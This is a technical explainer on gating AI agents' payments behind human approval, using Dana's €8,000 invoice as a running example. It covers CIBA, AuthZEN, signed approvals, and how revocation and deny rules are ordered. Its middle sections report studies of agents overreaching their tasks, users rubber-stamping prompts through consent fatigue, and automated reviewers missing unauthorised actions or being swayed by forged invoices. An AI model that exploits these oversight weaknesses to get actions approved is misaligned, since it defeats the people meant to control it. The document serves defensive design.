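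Notifying Dana after the fact only informs her. This suits a ledger entry that she can reverse, but after a bank transfer she can only try to get the money back. A rule such as "pay in ten minutes unless Dana objects" also counts as notification, because the payment goes through if she is in a meeting and doesn't respond.

| Requirement | What Dana does | What her action covers | If she does nothing |
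|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Confirms the order | That order | The gateway does not pay |
| Step-up authentication | Logs in again | Any request that needs such a login | The gateway does not pay |
| Wider scope | Consents to a new token | Every action in the new scope until expiry | The gateway does not pay |
| Notification | Reads a message | Nothing | The payment has already gone |

Vendors and standards groups do not use these terms consistently. McGuinness's *authorization denied is no longer enough* describes a control scheme called AARM with five possible decisions on an agent's action: allow, deny, modify, step-up and defer. In AARM, "step-up" means that a human must approve the action, and "defer" means waiting for more context. A company that buys a product with a "step-up" setting should therefore check whether the setting triggers a login or a human approval.

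### Asking Dana on another device

Dana is unlikely to be looking at the agent's screen when the gateway holds a payment. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify, lets a program request a user's consent through a separate device, often a phone. For the €8,000 order it would work like this:

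1. The gateway authenticates to the company's identity service and names Dana as the person to ask.
2. The identity service returns a request identifier with a time limit and contacts her phone.
3. Dana authenticates on the phone and accepts or rejects the request.
4. The gateway collects the result by asking at intervals, or the identity service notifies it.

Until Dana answers, the gateway gets the reply "authorization pending". If she rejects the request, it gets "access denied", and if time runs out, it gets "expired token" and has to start again. It gets a token only if she approves. Some identity services also require a user code, a secret that Dana has to supply before anyone can send a request to her phone. This stops strangers who know only her email address from sending her unwanted prompts.

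CIBA delivers the question reliably, but the core standard sets few requirements for what the question says. The text on the phone, called the binding message, is optional and should be short. It is meant to let the user see that two devices are dealing with the same transaction, and the standard's example is the code "W4SCT". Tapping "accept" under that code is a poor record of a decision to pay Belmont €8,000. ConnectID's profile for sharing identity details (2026) makes the message mandatory and requires a readable statement of purpose.

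Approval can also permit more than Dana intended. The gateway can redeem the request identifier only once, but it receives an access token in return, which a program can normally use repeatedly until it expires. In the standard's example, the token expires after two minutes, which is enough time for an agent to submit dozens of orders. The company can use OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests to limit the token to the approved payment, and the gateway can then reject any other.

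### How a decision point expresses "not yet"

Dana's answer has to reach the decision point, which can use AuthZEN to communicate with the enforcement point. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved AuthZEN's core as a final specification in January 2026, according to the foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). A decision is either allow or deny, but Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* notes that the decision point can attach more information, such as that step-up authentication is needed.

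McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, builds on this. The draft adds no third answer. The decision stays "false", and an extra object shows that the agent's side may request approval. A simplified reply to the €8,000 order would be:

```
{ "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "evaluation_id": "order-8000-belmont",
    "access_request": { "expires_at": "15:20" } } }
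```

For the €12,000 order, the reply would also be "false" but without the access_request object, so the gateway must treat the refusal as one that a request cannot lift. This design is sensible because an older gateway that does not recognise the object still reads "false" and refuses.

The gateway submits the order for approval before the deadline given in the reply and receives a handle for the pending task. The handle survives a restart, so a different process can resume the work hours or days later. The task may end as approved, denied, expired, cancelled or failed, and the gateway must treat any status it does not recognise as not approved.

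After an approval, the gateway still has to submit the order to the decision point again, with the approval attached, and the decision point evaluates it under current policy and facts before the payment can be released. Suppose somebody changes Belmont's account details at 15:30 and Dana approves at 15:50 without knowing. The seven-day rule now forbids the payment, so the decision point rejects it. If the gateway had resumed the order from 15:10 without a second evaluation, the money would have gone to the new account.

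McGuinness says the profile supplies missing authority, which a workflow creates, as distinct from missing information, which the caller could provide. This suggests that approval is a source of permission. The OpenID Foundation (2026), announcing the draft in June, gave the example of an agent whose payment to a vendor exceeds a threshold, which fits equally well with approval as a condition. The format supports both uses because the decision point evaluates the approval as one more fact. The company's policy writer therefore has to decide whether Dana's approval could ever release €12,000.

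### What makes an approval valid

An approval of a high-risk action should meet six conditions:

1. The system knows who the approver is, and the approver has authority over the matter.
2. The approver saw a full statement of the action.
3. The approval covers exactly that action.
4. It works once.
5. It has a time limit.
6. If nobody answers, the system refuses.

Dana can identify herself with her passkey, but her authority may change while a payment waits. In Vuppala's design in Biometric Update, the service that makes the change therefore checks again after the approval that the approver still has authority over the resource and that the requester is still eligible. It takes the approved details from the workflow record, not from the agent. McGuinness's draft permits software approvers, which need delegated authority as much as a person does.

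EU payment law already ties approval to the specific action. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the authentication code for an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. A fraudster who intercepts the code for an €8,000 payment to Belmont cannot use it to send the money elsewhere. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, count this rule, known as dynamic linking, among the closest precedents for approving agents' actions. They add that the rule assumes the customer deals directly with a trusted app, whereas here an agent stands between them.

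SUDP extends the idea from payments to any operation that needs a stored credential. The agent proposes an operation in a standard form, and the user signs it before the credential's custodian, here Dana's gateway, carries it out.

| Part of the description | Entry for Dana's payment |
|---|---|
| Action | Use the bank credential to pay €8,000 to Belmont's account for one numbered invoice |
| Who may redeem the approval | The payment gateway |
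| Validity | Until 15:40, one use |

Let *o* be this description, *r* a random value that the gateway issues for this request, and H a hash function, whose fingerprint of a text nobody can practically match with a different text. Dana's device computes

*β* = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*))

and signs it. The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of text, and the label is a fixed string that prevents anyone from reusing the fingerprint for another purpose. The gateway recomputes *β* from the order it is about to carry out. If someone has changed the account number or the amount since Dana signed, the fingerprints differ and the signature fails. Her device also sends a key that the gateway needs to unlock the stored bank credential. Someone who steals the gateway's stored data therefore still cannot pay anyone.

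The approval should include a field that names the invoice. With only an amount and a payee, the agent could use Dana's approval of one €8,000 invoice from Belmont to pay another for the same amount.

The signature covers the text of the description, so the text must have one meaning. Yu and colleagues warn that an ambiguous encoding defeats the scheme however strong the hash function is. For example, "8.000" means eight thousand to a German reader and eight to an English reader. Their design therefore requires both ends to write every description in the same fixed format.

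The text on Dana's screen also needs protection. If the payments agent writes it, the agent can display "Belmont, €8,000" above an order for a different account. SUDP requires the user's own trusted software to produce the text from the description, completely and always in the same way. Whoever installs the system must ensure this, as the cryptography cannot enforce it. If a phone cuts off the last digits of the account number, Dana's signature is still valid, even though she did not see all the payment details.

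Reviewers also need to see more than the order itself. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends showing them the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, with the main points highlighted. Dana's screen should separate what the gateway has verified, such as the date of the last account change, from what the agent claims, because an agent misled by a forged invoice will give a well-organized but misleading explanation.

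Single use involves two separate limits. In SUDP, the random value *r* works once, and the gateway discards it even if a later check fails, so nobody can submit the same signed approval twice. The description separately limits how many times the gateway may carry out the operation. For a payment the limit is one, but a user may allow unlimited uses of something harmless, such as reading an inbox. In McGuinness's draft, an approval typically covers a class of future requests, by default those with the same subject, action, resource and relevant context. A repeat of the same payment would match, so the company's policy must also mark the approval as used.

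Under the draft, the decision point has to specify which contextual details are relevant to an approval. If it specifies none, only the subject, resource and action count. Suppose the company's software describes the resource as "Belmont's account" and the action as "pay", and puts the amount in the context. If the decision point doesn't mark the amount as relevant, an approval for €8,000 would also match an order for €9,500.

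A single-use approval must still allow legitimate retries. If the gateway accepts an order but its reply gets lost, the agent will send the order again. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new, so one approval produces one payment however many times the agent retries.

Approvals need a time limit because the facts behind them go out of date. SUDP's random values last for minutes, and each description has its own expiry. Where approval is only a condition, it also cannot outlast the grant. If the second agent's grant expires at 16:00 and Dana approves at 16:10, the gateway still refuses. The payments agent can then issue another grant, because its own lasts until 18:00.

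AWS recommends a deadline for every approval request. Without one, an agent may wait indefinitely for a reviewer who is on holiday. When the deadline passes, the system can try a second reviewer or a manager, or default to a safe result, typically blocking the operation. The second reviewer must also meet the first condition, so the gateway should not pass Dana's €8,000 request to the colleague who may delegate only €2,000. AWS also advises recording the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the answer.

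Reviewers who see the same routine request every day will want to approve it permanently. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each one covers a specific command, resource or pattern of values, and if the company can audit and revoke it. AWS rejects blanket approvals for a whole type of operation. A standing approval is a grant, so "always pay Belmont's monthly hosting invoice" needs a limit and an expiry like any other grant.

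### Which unknowns an approval can cure

A gateway that lacks a fact could simply ask Dana. Whether her answer helps depends on three premises.

- An approval adds a decision by one person, and that decision is the only new evidence.
- A person can pass on only authority they have.
- A grant needs a recipient that the gateway can recognise.

Suppose the delegation chain for the €8,000 order has a missing link. The gateway then cannot tell whether the grant covers the payment, so the first premise, *G*, is unknown. If approval is a condition, Dana's "yes" only confirms the payment. The result is unknown AND true, which is still unknown, and the gateway refuses. If approval is a source of permission, her "yes" is a new grant, which makes the whole expression true despite the missing link. The question on her screen should then spell out what she is granting: "Allow the second agent to pay Belmont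 €8,000 until 15:40?"

The other two premises set the limits of this remedy.

| Unknown | Can Dana cure it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The grant has no expiry | Yes | She can issue a new grant with one |
| A link in the chain is missing | Yes, if the gateway recognises the last agent | She can grant the authority to that agent directly |
| Which manager the agent is working for | Yes, if the payment is within her limit | She can adopt the payment as her own |
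| Whether someone revoked the grant | Only if nobody else could have revoked it | Her new grant must not undo a withdrawal by security staff |
| When the supplier's account last changed | Only by obtaining evidence | Her approval does not establish the date |
| Who the agent is | No | The gateway cannot tell who would receive the grant |
| Whether an unfamiliar issuer is honest | No, unless vetting issuers is her job | Her authority covers payments |
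| Whether she has authority herself | No | Someone else has to establish it |

The practical difficulty with the third row is that the gateway must know whom to ask. It should find the responsible manager in the company's purchase records, because an agent that could choose its own approver would choose a lenient one, or a fraudster could choose for it. Similarly, in CIBA, if the identity service cannot identify the user the program means, it returns an error and contacts nobody.

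Dana can arguably help even when the agent is unidentified. SUDP treats the agent as untrusted throughout and never gives it a credential it could reuse. If Dana recognises the invoice and wants to pay it, it may not matter which program showed it to her, since a paper invoice can also come from anyone.

Dana can adopt an unknown agent's proposal as her own payment. She then gives the instruction herself and the company's gateway carries it out, so she grants the agent no authority. She cannot make the agent itself authorised, because she cannot tell from a screen who controls it or what it will do next. Even SUDP assumes that its parties communicate over an authenticated channel.

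Accepting proposals from anyone is also risky. Any fraudster with a plausible invoice could ask Dana to approve it, and she would approve some of them. SUDP also returns the result of an operation to the agent, and that result may contain private data. CIBA authenticates a program before contacting the user, and rejects it if authentication fails. The gateway should do the same for payments, and strangers can send their invoices to the accounts department instead.

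### Should an informed person always be able to decide?

One objection to this is that software should refer every doubtful case to an informed person and do what that person decides. Dana knows her suppliers, can telephone them, and can see that a late payment would stop a production line. The person who wrote the rules last spring could not have foreseen any of this.

The value of Dana's approval depends largely on whether she is informed. If the account's change date is missing, she lacks it just as the gateway does, though she may see the agent's guess. She can find out the date by calling Belmont on a number she already had, then ask the staff who maintain the supplier register to correct it. The gateway can then apply the seven-day rule to a known date, and her approval may no longer be necessary.

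Knowing more about a request also does not give someone the authority to approve it. The colleague with the €2,000 limit may know more about Belmont's invoices than anyone else in the company but still has no right to approve €8,000. Such limits protect the company from mistakes by its staff and from persuasive callers. If any well-informed employee could lift a limit by approving a request, the limit would not protect against either. How well people judge such requests in practice is a separate empirical question, and whether an approval should ever override a written prohibition is also a separate question.

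The objection is right that a person must be able to handle unexpected cases. If a company provides no way to do this, its staff will create one, often by lending the agent a password. The company can remedy this by sending such cases to someone authorized to change the grant or the rule, and recording the change. Under McGuinness's draft, a request can carry an emergency flag to seek a faster procedure with additional auditing. In Vuppala's example, when a dashboard's owner is away, the assistant offers to send the request to a backup approver if company policy names one.

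Suppose Belmont threatens at 17:00 to stop deliveries unless it receives the €12,000 today. If Dana's own authority covers the payment, she can log in and pay the invoice herself, or issue a one-off grant that names the invoice and expires at 17:30. Otherwise, she has to find someone whose authority covers it. In each case, the agent's original request stays refused.

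## How reliably people judge approval requests

When the gateway holds an €8,000 payment for Dana's approval, the company assumes that she will stop wrongful payments more often than chance, without refusing too many proper ones or spending too long reading requests. An approver who refused one request in ten at random would refuse 10 per cent of the wrongful requests and 10 per cent of the proper ones. An approver therefore does better than chance only if *s*, the share of wrongful requests refused, is greater than *f*, the share of proper requests refused.

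Suppose the company's agents make 1,000 requests a month, 5 of them wrongful, and Dana reads them all. If she stops 60 per cent of the wrongful requests and refuses 2 per cent of the proper ones, she stops 3 wrongful actions, lets 2 through and refuses about 20 proper requests. She does far better than chance, but about 20 of her 23 refusals are mistakes because proper requests are so much more common.

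### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

People who doubt that human approval is reliable often cite how rarely users refuse requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent and says this suggests that many users approve by reflex.

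But a high approval rate may mean only that most requests are proper. In the example, Dana approves 97.7 per cent of requests while stopping most of the wrongful ones. A perfect approver would approve 99.5 per cent, and someone who never read the requests would approve them all. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what the agent asks them. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure isn't evidence that people catch dangerous actions more often in plans than in single commands.

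To measure *s*, someone has to know which requests were wrongful, and the practical way to know is to plant them.

### Experiments with planted requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused the request 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time.

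In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked most of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1 per cent of the required ones.

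Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a prompt that shows only the last step hides the violation. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests.

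| Study and condition | Wrongful requests stopped | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one planted command per tester | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, with the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% |
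| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% |

In studies that report both rates, people did much better than chance. The Claude Code testers probably did too, since ordinary users refuse only 3 per cent of prompts. However, this compares two different groups, testers and ordinary users.

The gap between 13.6 and 59.6 per cent has several likely causes. The testers were busy with a coding task that the prompts interrupted, while participants in the other studies only had to review requests. Yan described every action in plain language, including the recipient or amount, whereas a coding agent's prompt shows a command. Participants who saw wrongful requests every few minutes also had good reason to be suspicious. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not harm their own projects. Anthropic was also launching a product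 that replaces these prompts. All three studies used simulated harm, so none of them measured Dana's rate. Her company could measure it by occasionally sending her a forged order that the gateway will never pay.

Better screens appear to help, mostly by supplying facts. Compared with a log of the same facts, a screen organised around their combined effect cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

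The fullest screen also made people refuse more proper requests. If the same rates held for the 1,000 requests in the example, using this screen instead of the short description would stop about 1.5 more wrongful actions, but people would refuse about 58 more proper requests. That is worthwhile for €8,000 payments but not for minor file edits. The median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3, so such screens are practical only if a company rarely asks for approval.

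### What repeated requests do to attention

NIST warned in its August post that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compared the problem to attacks in which an intruder sends an account's owner repeated login prompts until they approve one. An agent's requests can have the same effect without an attacker, because users learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. The approval log then becomes unreliable too, because it records that a user authorised a payment even if they never read the request.

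The post reports no measurements, but in Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3 per cent of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. Part of the drop may arise because people who click quickly see more prompts and so make up more of the later group.

Users report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skim them and 20.6 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people seldom like to admit this. But 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete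 or gain privileges.

This also applies to other software. In 2012, Felt and others studied whether Android users noticed and understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the study, few users did either. In a large field study in 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that how well browser security warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

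Some users turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, some prompts named a script but did not show what it would do.

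Experienced users may be replacing approval with supervision. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Supervision suits work on code that a developer can restore, but not bank transfers.

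### Sending only the riskiest requests to the approver

Suppose the company ranks the 1,000 requests by risk and sends Dana only the top 50, which contain 4 of the 5 wrongful ones. Her rates stay the same, and the other 950 requests pass if they satisfy the gateway's rules.

| | Dana reads all 1,000 | Dana reads the riskiest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful actions stopped | 3 | 2.4 |
| Wrongful actions let through | 2 | 2.6 |
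| Proper requests refused | About 20 | About 1 |
| Share of her refusals that are correct | 13% | 72% |

Of the 2.6, she approves 1.6 by mistake and never sees the other 1. She has 950 fewer requests to read, and her refusals are usually right, so staff have more reason to take them seriously. At the median times from Hossain and colleagues' study, 1,000 short prompts would take about four and a half hours, and 50 full screens would take less than half an hour.

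If her rates stayed the same, reading everything could still be worth it for large payments. At the earlier figures of €8,000 for a wrongful payment and €50 for delaying a proper one, mistakes cost about €17,000 when she reads all 1,000 requests and about €20,800 when she reads 50. The difference of about €3,800 is worth more than four hours of her time. The case for asking her less often depends on her attention falling as the number of requests grows. If she stops only half of the wrongful requests when she has to read all 1,000, reading them all no longer has an advantage. In Anthropic's experiment, the rate fell by more than two thirds.

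*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. When reviewers tire, safety is highest if they receive only some of the requests, because routine requests use up the attention needed to catch dangerous ones. The best number to send depends on how fast the simulated reviewers tire, and the simulation contains no human data.

How the requests are ranked matters as much as how many Dana sees. If fifty were picked at random, they would include a wrongful one only about a quarter of the time, and Dana would stop 0.15 wrongful actions a month. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also finds that, under assumed levels of fatigue, fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. AWS advises against using a language model to rank requests if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, since a forged invoice could lead the model to rate the payment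 as low-risk. It recommends fixed rules, optionally supplemented by a model's assessment. At Dana's gateway, those rules could combine the action's risk grade with signs such as an unusual hour or a sudden run of payments.

### Plans, standing approvals and learned preferences

A company can also ask fewer questions by grouping several actions into one request. Dana could approve one plan in the morning, "pay these 14 invoices, €41,000 in total", instead of 14 separate payments. She would see the total and notice an invoice that the agent had split in two. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy for consent fatigue, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that ask for approval of a plan instead of each step.

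The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it does not show how many wrongful actions they catch. The main weakness of approving plans, as Zhou and Zhang note, is that the agent may not know its whole plan at the start. If the payments agent finds a fifteenth invoice at noon, Dana has not approved it. The gateway therefore has to compare every order with the approved list, including the account number, and hold any that differ.

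Standing approvals remove questions about routine work for longer. Besides the limits on scope described earlier, AWS wants these approvals to exclude high-risk operations or require them to be confirmed again at set intervals. Dana might approve payment of Belmont's monthly hosting invoice in this way, up to €900 and to one account. She needs to judge carefully when she writes the rule, because she won't be asked about each payment.

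Users often write rules that are far too broad. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command as of June 2026. Another 43 per cent had rules that allowed almost as much, such as permission to run any Python program.

In Yan's study, one group of 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked about everything. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked.

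It is unclear why the participants who wrote rules approved so many requests. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the earlier participants, who were randomly assigned, showed a similar gap. Choosing "never" instead of "ask" would have blocked every request for private data without hindering the task, because all of those requests in the study were excessive. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never".

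Software can instead try to predict the user's decision. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected decisions from 205 people on sharing personal data and trained a system to predict them. It was right 66.9 per cent of the time with no history of the user's own decisions, and 85.1 per cent overall. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time. Such a system could spare people many small questions about data, but about one in seven predictions overall was wrong, and the study did not cover payments.

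Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals can also learn bad habits. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. If Dana clicks through 40 payments without reading them, the software will learn to predict that she approves payments. It can use that prediction to suggest a rule for her to confirm, but it shouldn't release money on the prediction alone.

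### Automated reviewers

The remaining option is to have a second model judge each action. Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it is the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan from release 2.1.283. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

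The review has two stages. A quick filter tends to block too much, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's first tests, the slower stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also raised misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

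The newer version blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so those testers added almost nothing. Willison, a software developer, accepts that automatic review is better than constant questions but notes that 11 per cent of the commands still got through.

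In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it accepted a request to "clean up" a proposed change as consent to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user had not mentioned. Such errors matter for payments because an approval is also meant to establish whether the principal authorised the exact effect.

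An independent stress test, reported in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found much higher error rates. An earlier version of auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of authorised ones across 128 scenarios, in which the user's instructions varied in precision. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the reviewing model because Claude Code allows some kinds, such as edits inside the project, without review. The model missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised actions that did reach it. The researchers, who used another model for much of the labelling, built the scenarios to be ambiguous, so the figures describe hard cases rather than normal work.

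At Anthropic's early rates, a reviewer handling the 1,000 requests would stop about 4 of the 5 wrongful actions and block about 4 proper ones. At the stress test's rates, it would stop about 1 wrongful action and block about 197 proper ones. Because the results vary so much, a company needs to test a reviewer on its own requests, including the vague ones, before relying on it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with its experiment, because someone who gets three important requests a day, with the relevant facts on the screen, works under different conditions from a tester on the fiftieth prompt. Dana's company can combine human and automated review by letting the automated reviewer add holds but never lift them. The reviewer could then stop a suspicious €3,200 payment that the rules would have allowed, while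 an €8,000 payment would still wait for Dana.

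## How to order revocation, denial, approval and permission

If an automated reviewer can add holds but never lift them, a hold outweighs a permission. The gateway needs to rank revocation, denial, required approval and permission, because more than one can apply to the same payment. For example, when the second agent asks to pay Belmont €8,000, Dana's grant permits the payment, but the €5,000 rule requires her approval. The seven-day rule may also forbid the payment, and Dana may have withdrawn the grant a minute earlier.

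### Removing a grant and forbidding an action

Revocation removes one grant, so another valid grant may still permit the same action. An explicit deny blocks the action whatever grants exist. Suppose Dana and a colleague have each authorised the second agent to pay Belmont's smaller invoices. If Dana withdraws her grant, the agent can still pay those invoices under the colleague's grant. If the company writes a rule that the agent must not pay Belmont, the agent cannot pay the invoices under anyone's grant.

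A denial can also come before any grant. Cramer and Casini note in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that a revocation takes away rights an agent already has, whereas a denial can stop later grants from taking effect.

In 2001 Hagström and others classified revocations by three choices drawn from database systems. The table applies these choices to Dana withdrawing the payments agent's grant.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
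|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the payments agent loses authority | Global: the agents it delegated to lose theirs too |
| Dominance | Weak: grants from other people stay | Strong: Dana also cancels grants from people whose own rights depend on her |
| Resilience | Delete: the grant disappears, and someone else may issue a similar one | Negative: a recorded prohibition overrules new grants until someone lifts it |

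These choices give eight kinds of revocation. VERA, which cancels an agent's authority only when no other valid path remains, performs a weak, global deletion.

Why a grant is ending determines whether the grants made under it should end too. Cramer and Casini contrast an employee who moves to another post, whose earlier grants to others should stand, with one who has abused their rights, whose grants should be revoked. A local revocation, which leaves those grants in place, takes extra work at Dana's gateway. A sub-agent's delegation chain runs through the withdrawn grant, so Dana would have to give the sub-agent a direct grant instead.

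Deleting the grant is enough if Dana has finished with the payments agent. But if an attacker may control the agent, security staff should also record a prohibition so that a colleague can't authorise the agent again.

Cramer and Casini also found cases in which the 2001 definitions give odd results. Suppose Dana has directly authorised the payments agent and the second agent. She makes a strong, global deletion of the payments agent's authority just as that agent delegates to the second one. If the delegation arrives first, the second agent loses even the authority it had directly from Dana. If the deletion arrives first, the second agent keeps that authority, although the order of two messages a few milliseconds apart should not decide this.

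Deleting a grant also leaves no record. Suppose a security analyst with strong revocation rights deletes the payments agent's grant, and the company later finds that an attacker was using the analyst's account. Taking away the analyst's rights does not restore the grant. Cramer and Casini therefore replace strong deletions with recorded prohibitions, which lapse when the person who issued them loses the right to do so. For payments, a company may still want Dana to confirm that the old grant should resume.

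### Five steps

A gateway can apply all these rules in the following order.

1. Refuse if it cannot establish that the credential and delegation chain are valid, unexpired and unrevoked.
2. Refuse if a deny rule applies, or if it cannot tell whether one applies.
3. Refuse if no grant permits the action.
4. Hold the request if it still needs an approval or another step-up.
5. Repeat these checks at the moment the action takes effect.

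The first step checks the specific grant a request relies on, so the second agent cannot fall back on the colleague's grant to pay Dana's invoice.

The first three steps all lead to refusal. If the gateway completes all three, changing their order cannot make it release money, but does affect what it reveals and what the agent does next.

If the gateway checked its deny rules before the credential, a fraudster could send forged payment orders for various suppliers and learn from the refusals which of them had recently changed their bank details. That would help someone planning to send a false invoice. The gateway also cannot apply a rule such as "the second agent must not pay Castor" until it knows which agent sent the request. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes how Amazon's cloud also authenticates the requester before it evaluates any policies.

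Checking for permission before prohibitions is dangerous if the gateway stops at the first match. Dana's grant covers the €8,000, so the gateway would never reach the seven-day rule and could send the money to a fraudster's account. Even a gateway that checks every rule may give an unhelpful reason for refusing. If the agent asks to pay €12,000 to a recently changed account and the gateway reports only that the grant stops at €10,000, the agent may ask Dana for a wider grant. If she issues one, the gateway will refuse the payment again, this time because the account changed recently.

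If the gateway requested approval before checking for permission, it would send Dana the €12,000 order too. If it then treated her "yes" as sufficient, it would release a payment that no grant covers.

Without the last check, the gateway would miss a grant withdrawn or an account changed while the payment waited for Dana.

### Asking only when the answer matters

Nobody should be asked to approve a payment that the gateway will refuse anyway. Asking Dana takes up attention she needs for other requests, and her approval creates a misleading record in which she appears to have authorised a forbidden payment. If the gateway repeatedly refuses payments she has just approved, she may reasonably conclude that it is broken and ask for a way around it.

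The gateway can avoid this with a trial evaluation. It evaluates the request as though Dana had already said yes, and contacts her only if the result is "allow". This is particularly useful with an engine such as Cedar, which can answer only allow or deny. The company can write its approval requirement as a forbid rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 5000 }
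unless { context has approved && context.approved };
```

For an unapproved payment of €8,000, Cedar returns "deny". The gateway then sends a trial request with "approved" set to true, gets "allow", and holds the payment for Dana's approval. For €12,000, the trial request still returns "deny", so the gateway refuses the payment without asking her. The gateway must never send money based on a trial result.

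Cedar's list of deciding rules would not be enough on its own to tell the two payments apart. When a forbid rule is satisfied, Cedar lists it and omits any satisfied permit rules. The list would contain only the approval rule for both amounts, although a grant covers only one of the payments.

OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) offers a closer precedent. Its "on-permit-apply-second" algorithm evaluates a second policy only if the first permits the request, and then returns the second policy's decision. The first policy could contain Dana's grant, and the second could require her approval.

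OASIS designed the algorithm to attach conditions to policies, and using it this way can lose a denial. If the first policy returns "deny", the pair returns "not applicable" unless the author has supplied a third policy, and another policy could then permit the payment. The company should therefore keep the seven-day rule outside the pair and combine the rule and the pair with deny-overrides, under which a single deny decides the result.

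### Taking the strictest answer

The steps look like a sequence, but the policy part of them does not depend on the order in which anyone wrote or loaded the rules. Give each answer a rank:

allow = 1, hold for approval = 2, deny = 3.

Let *R* be the set of answers from the grants and rules that apply to a request. An approval rule drops out of *R* once the request has the approval it requires. Then

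decision = max(*R*) if *R* contains an allow, and deny otherwise.

For the €8,000 payment to a recently changed account, *R* is {allow, hold, deny}. The highest answer is "deny" in all six possible orders, and repeating a rule does not change this result.

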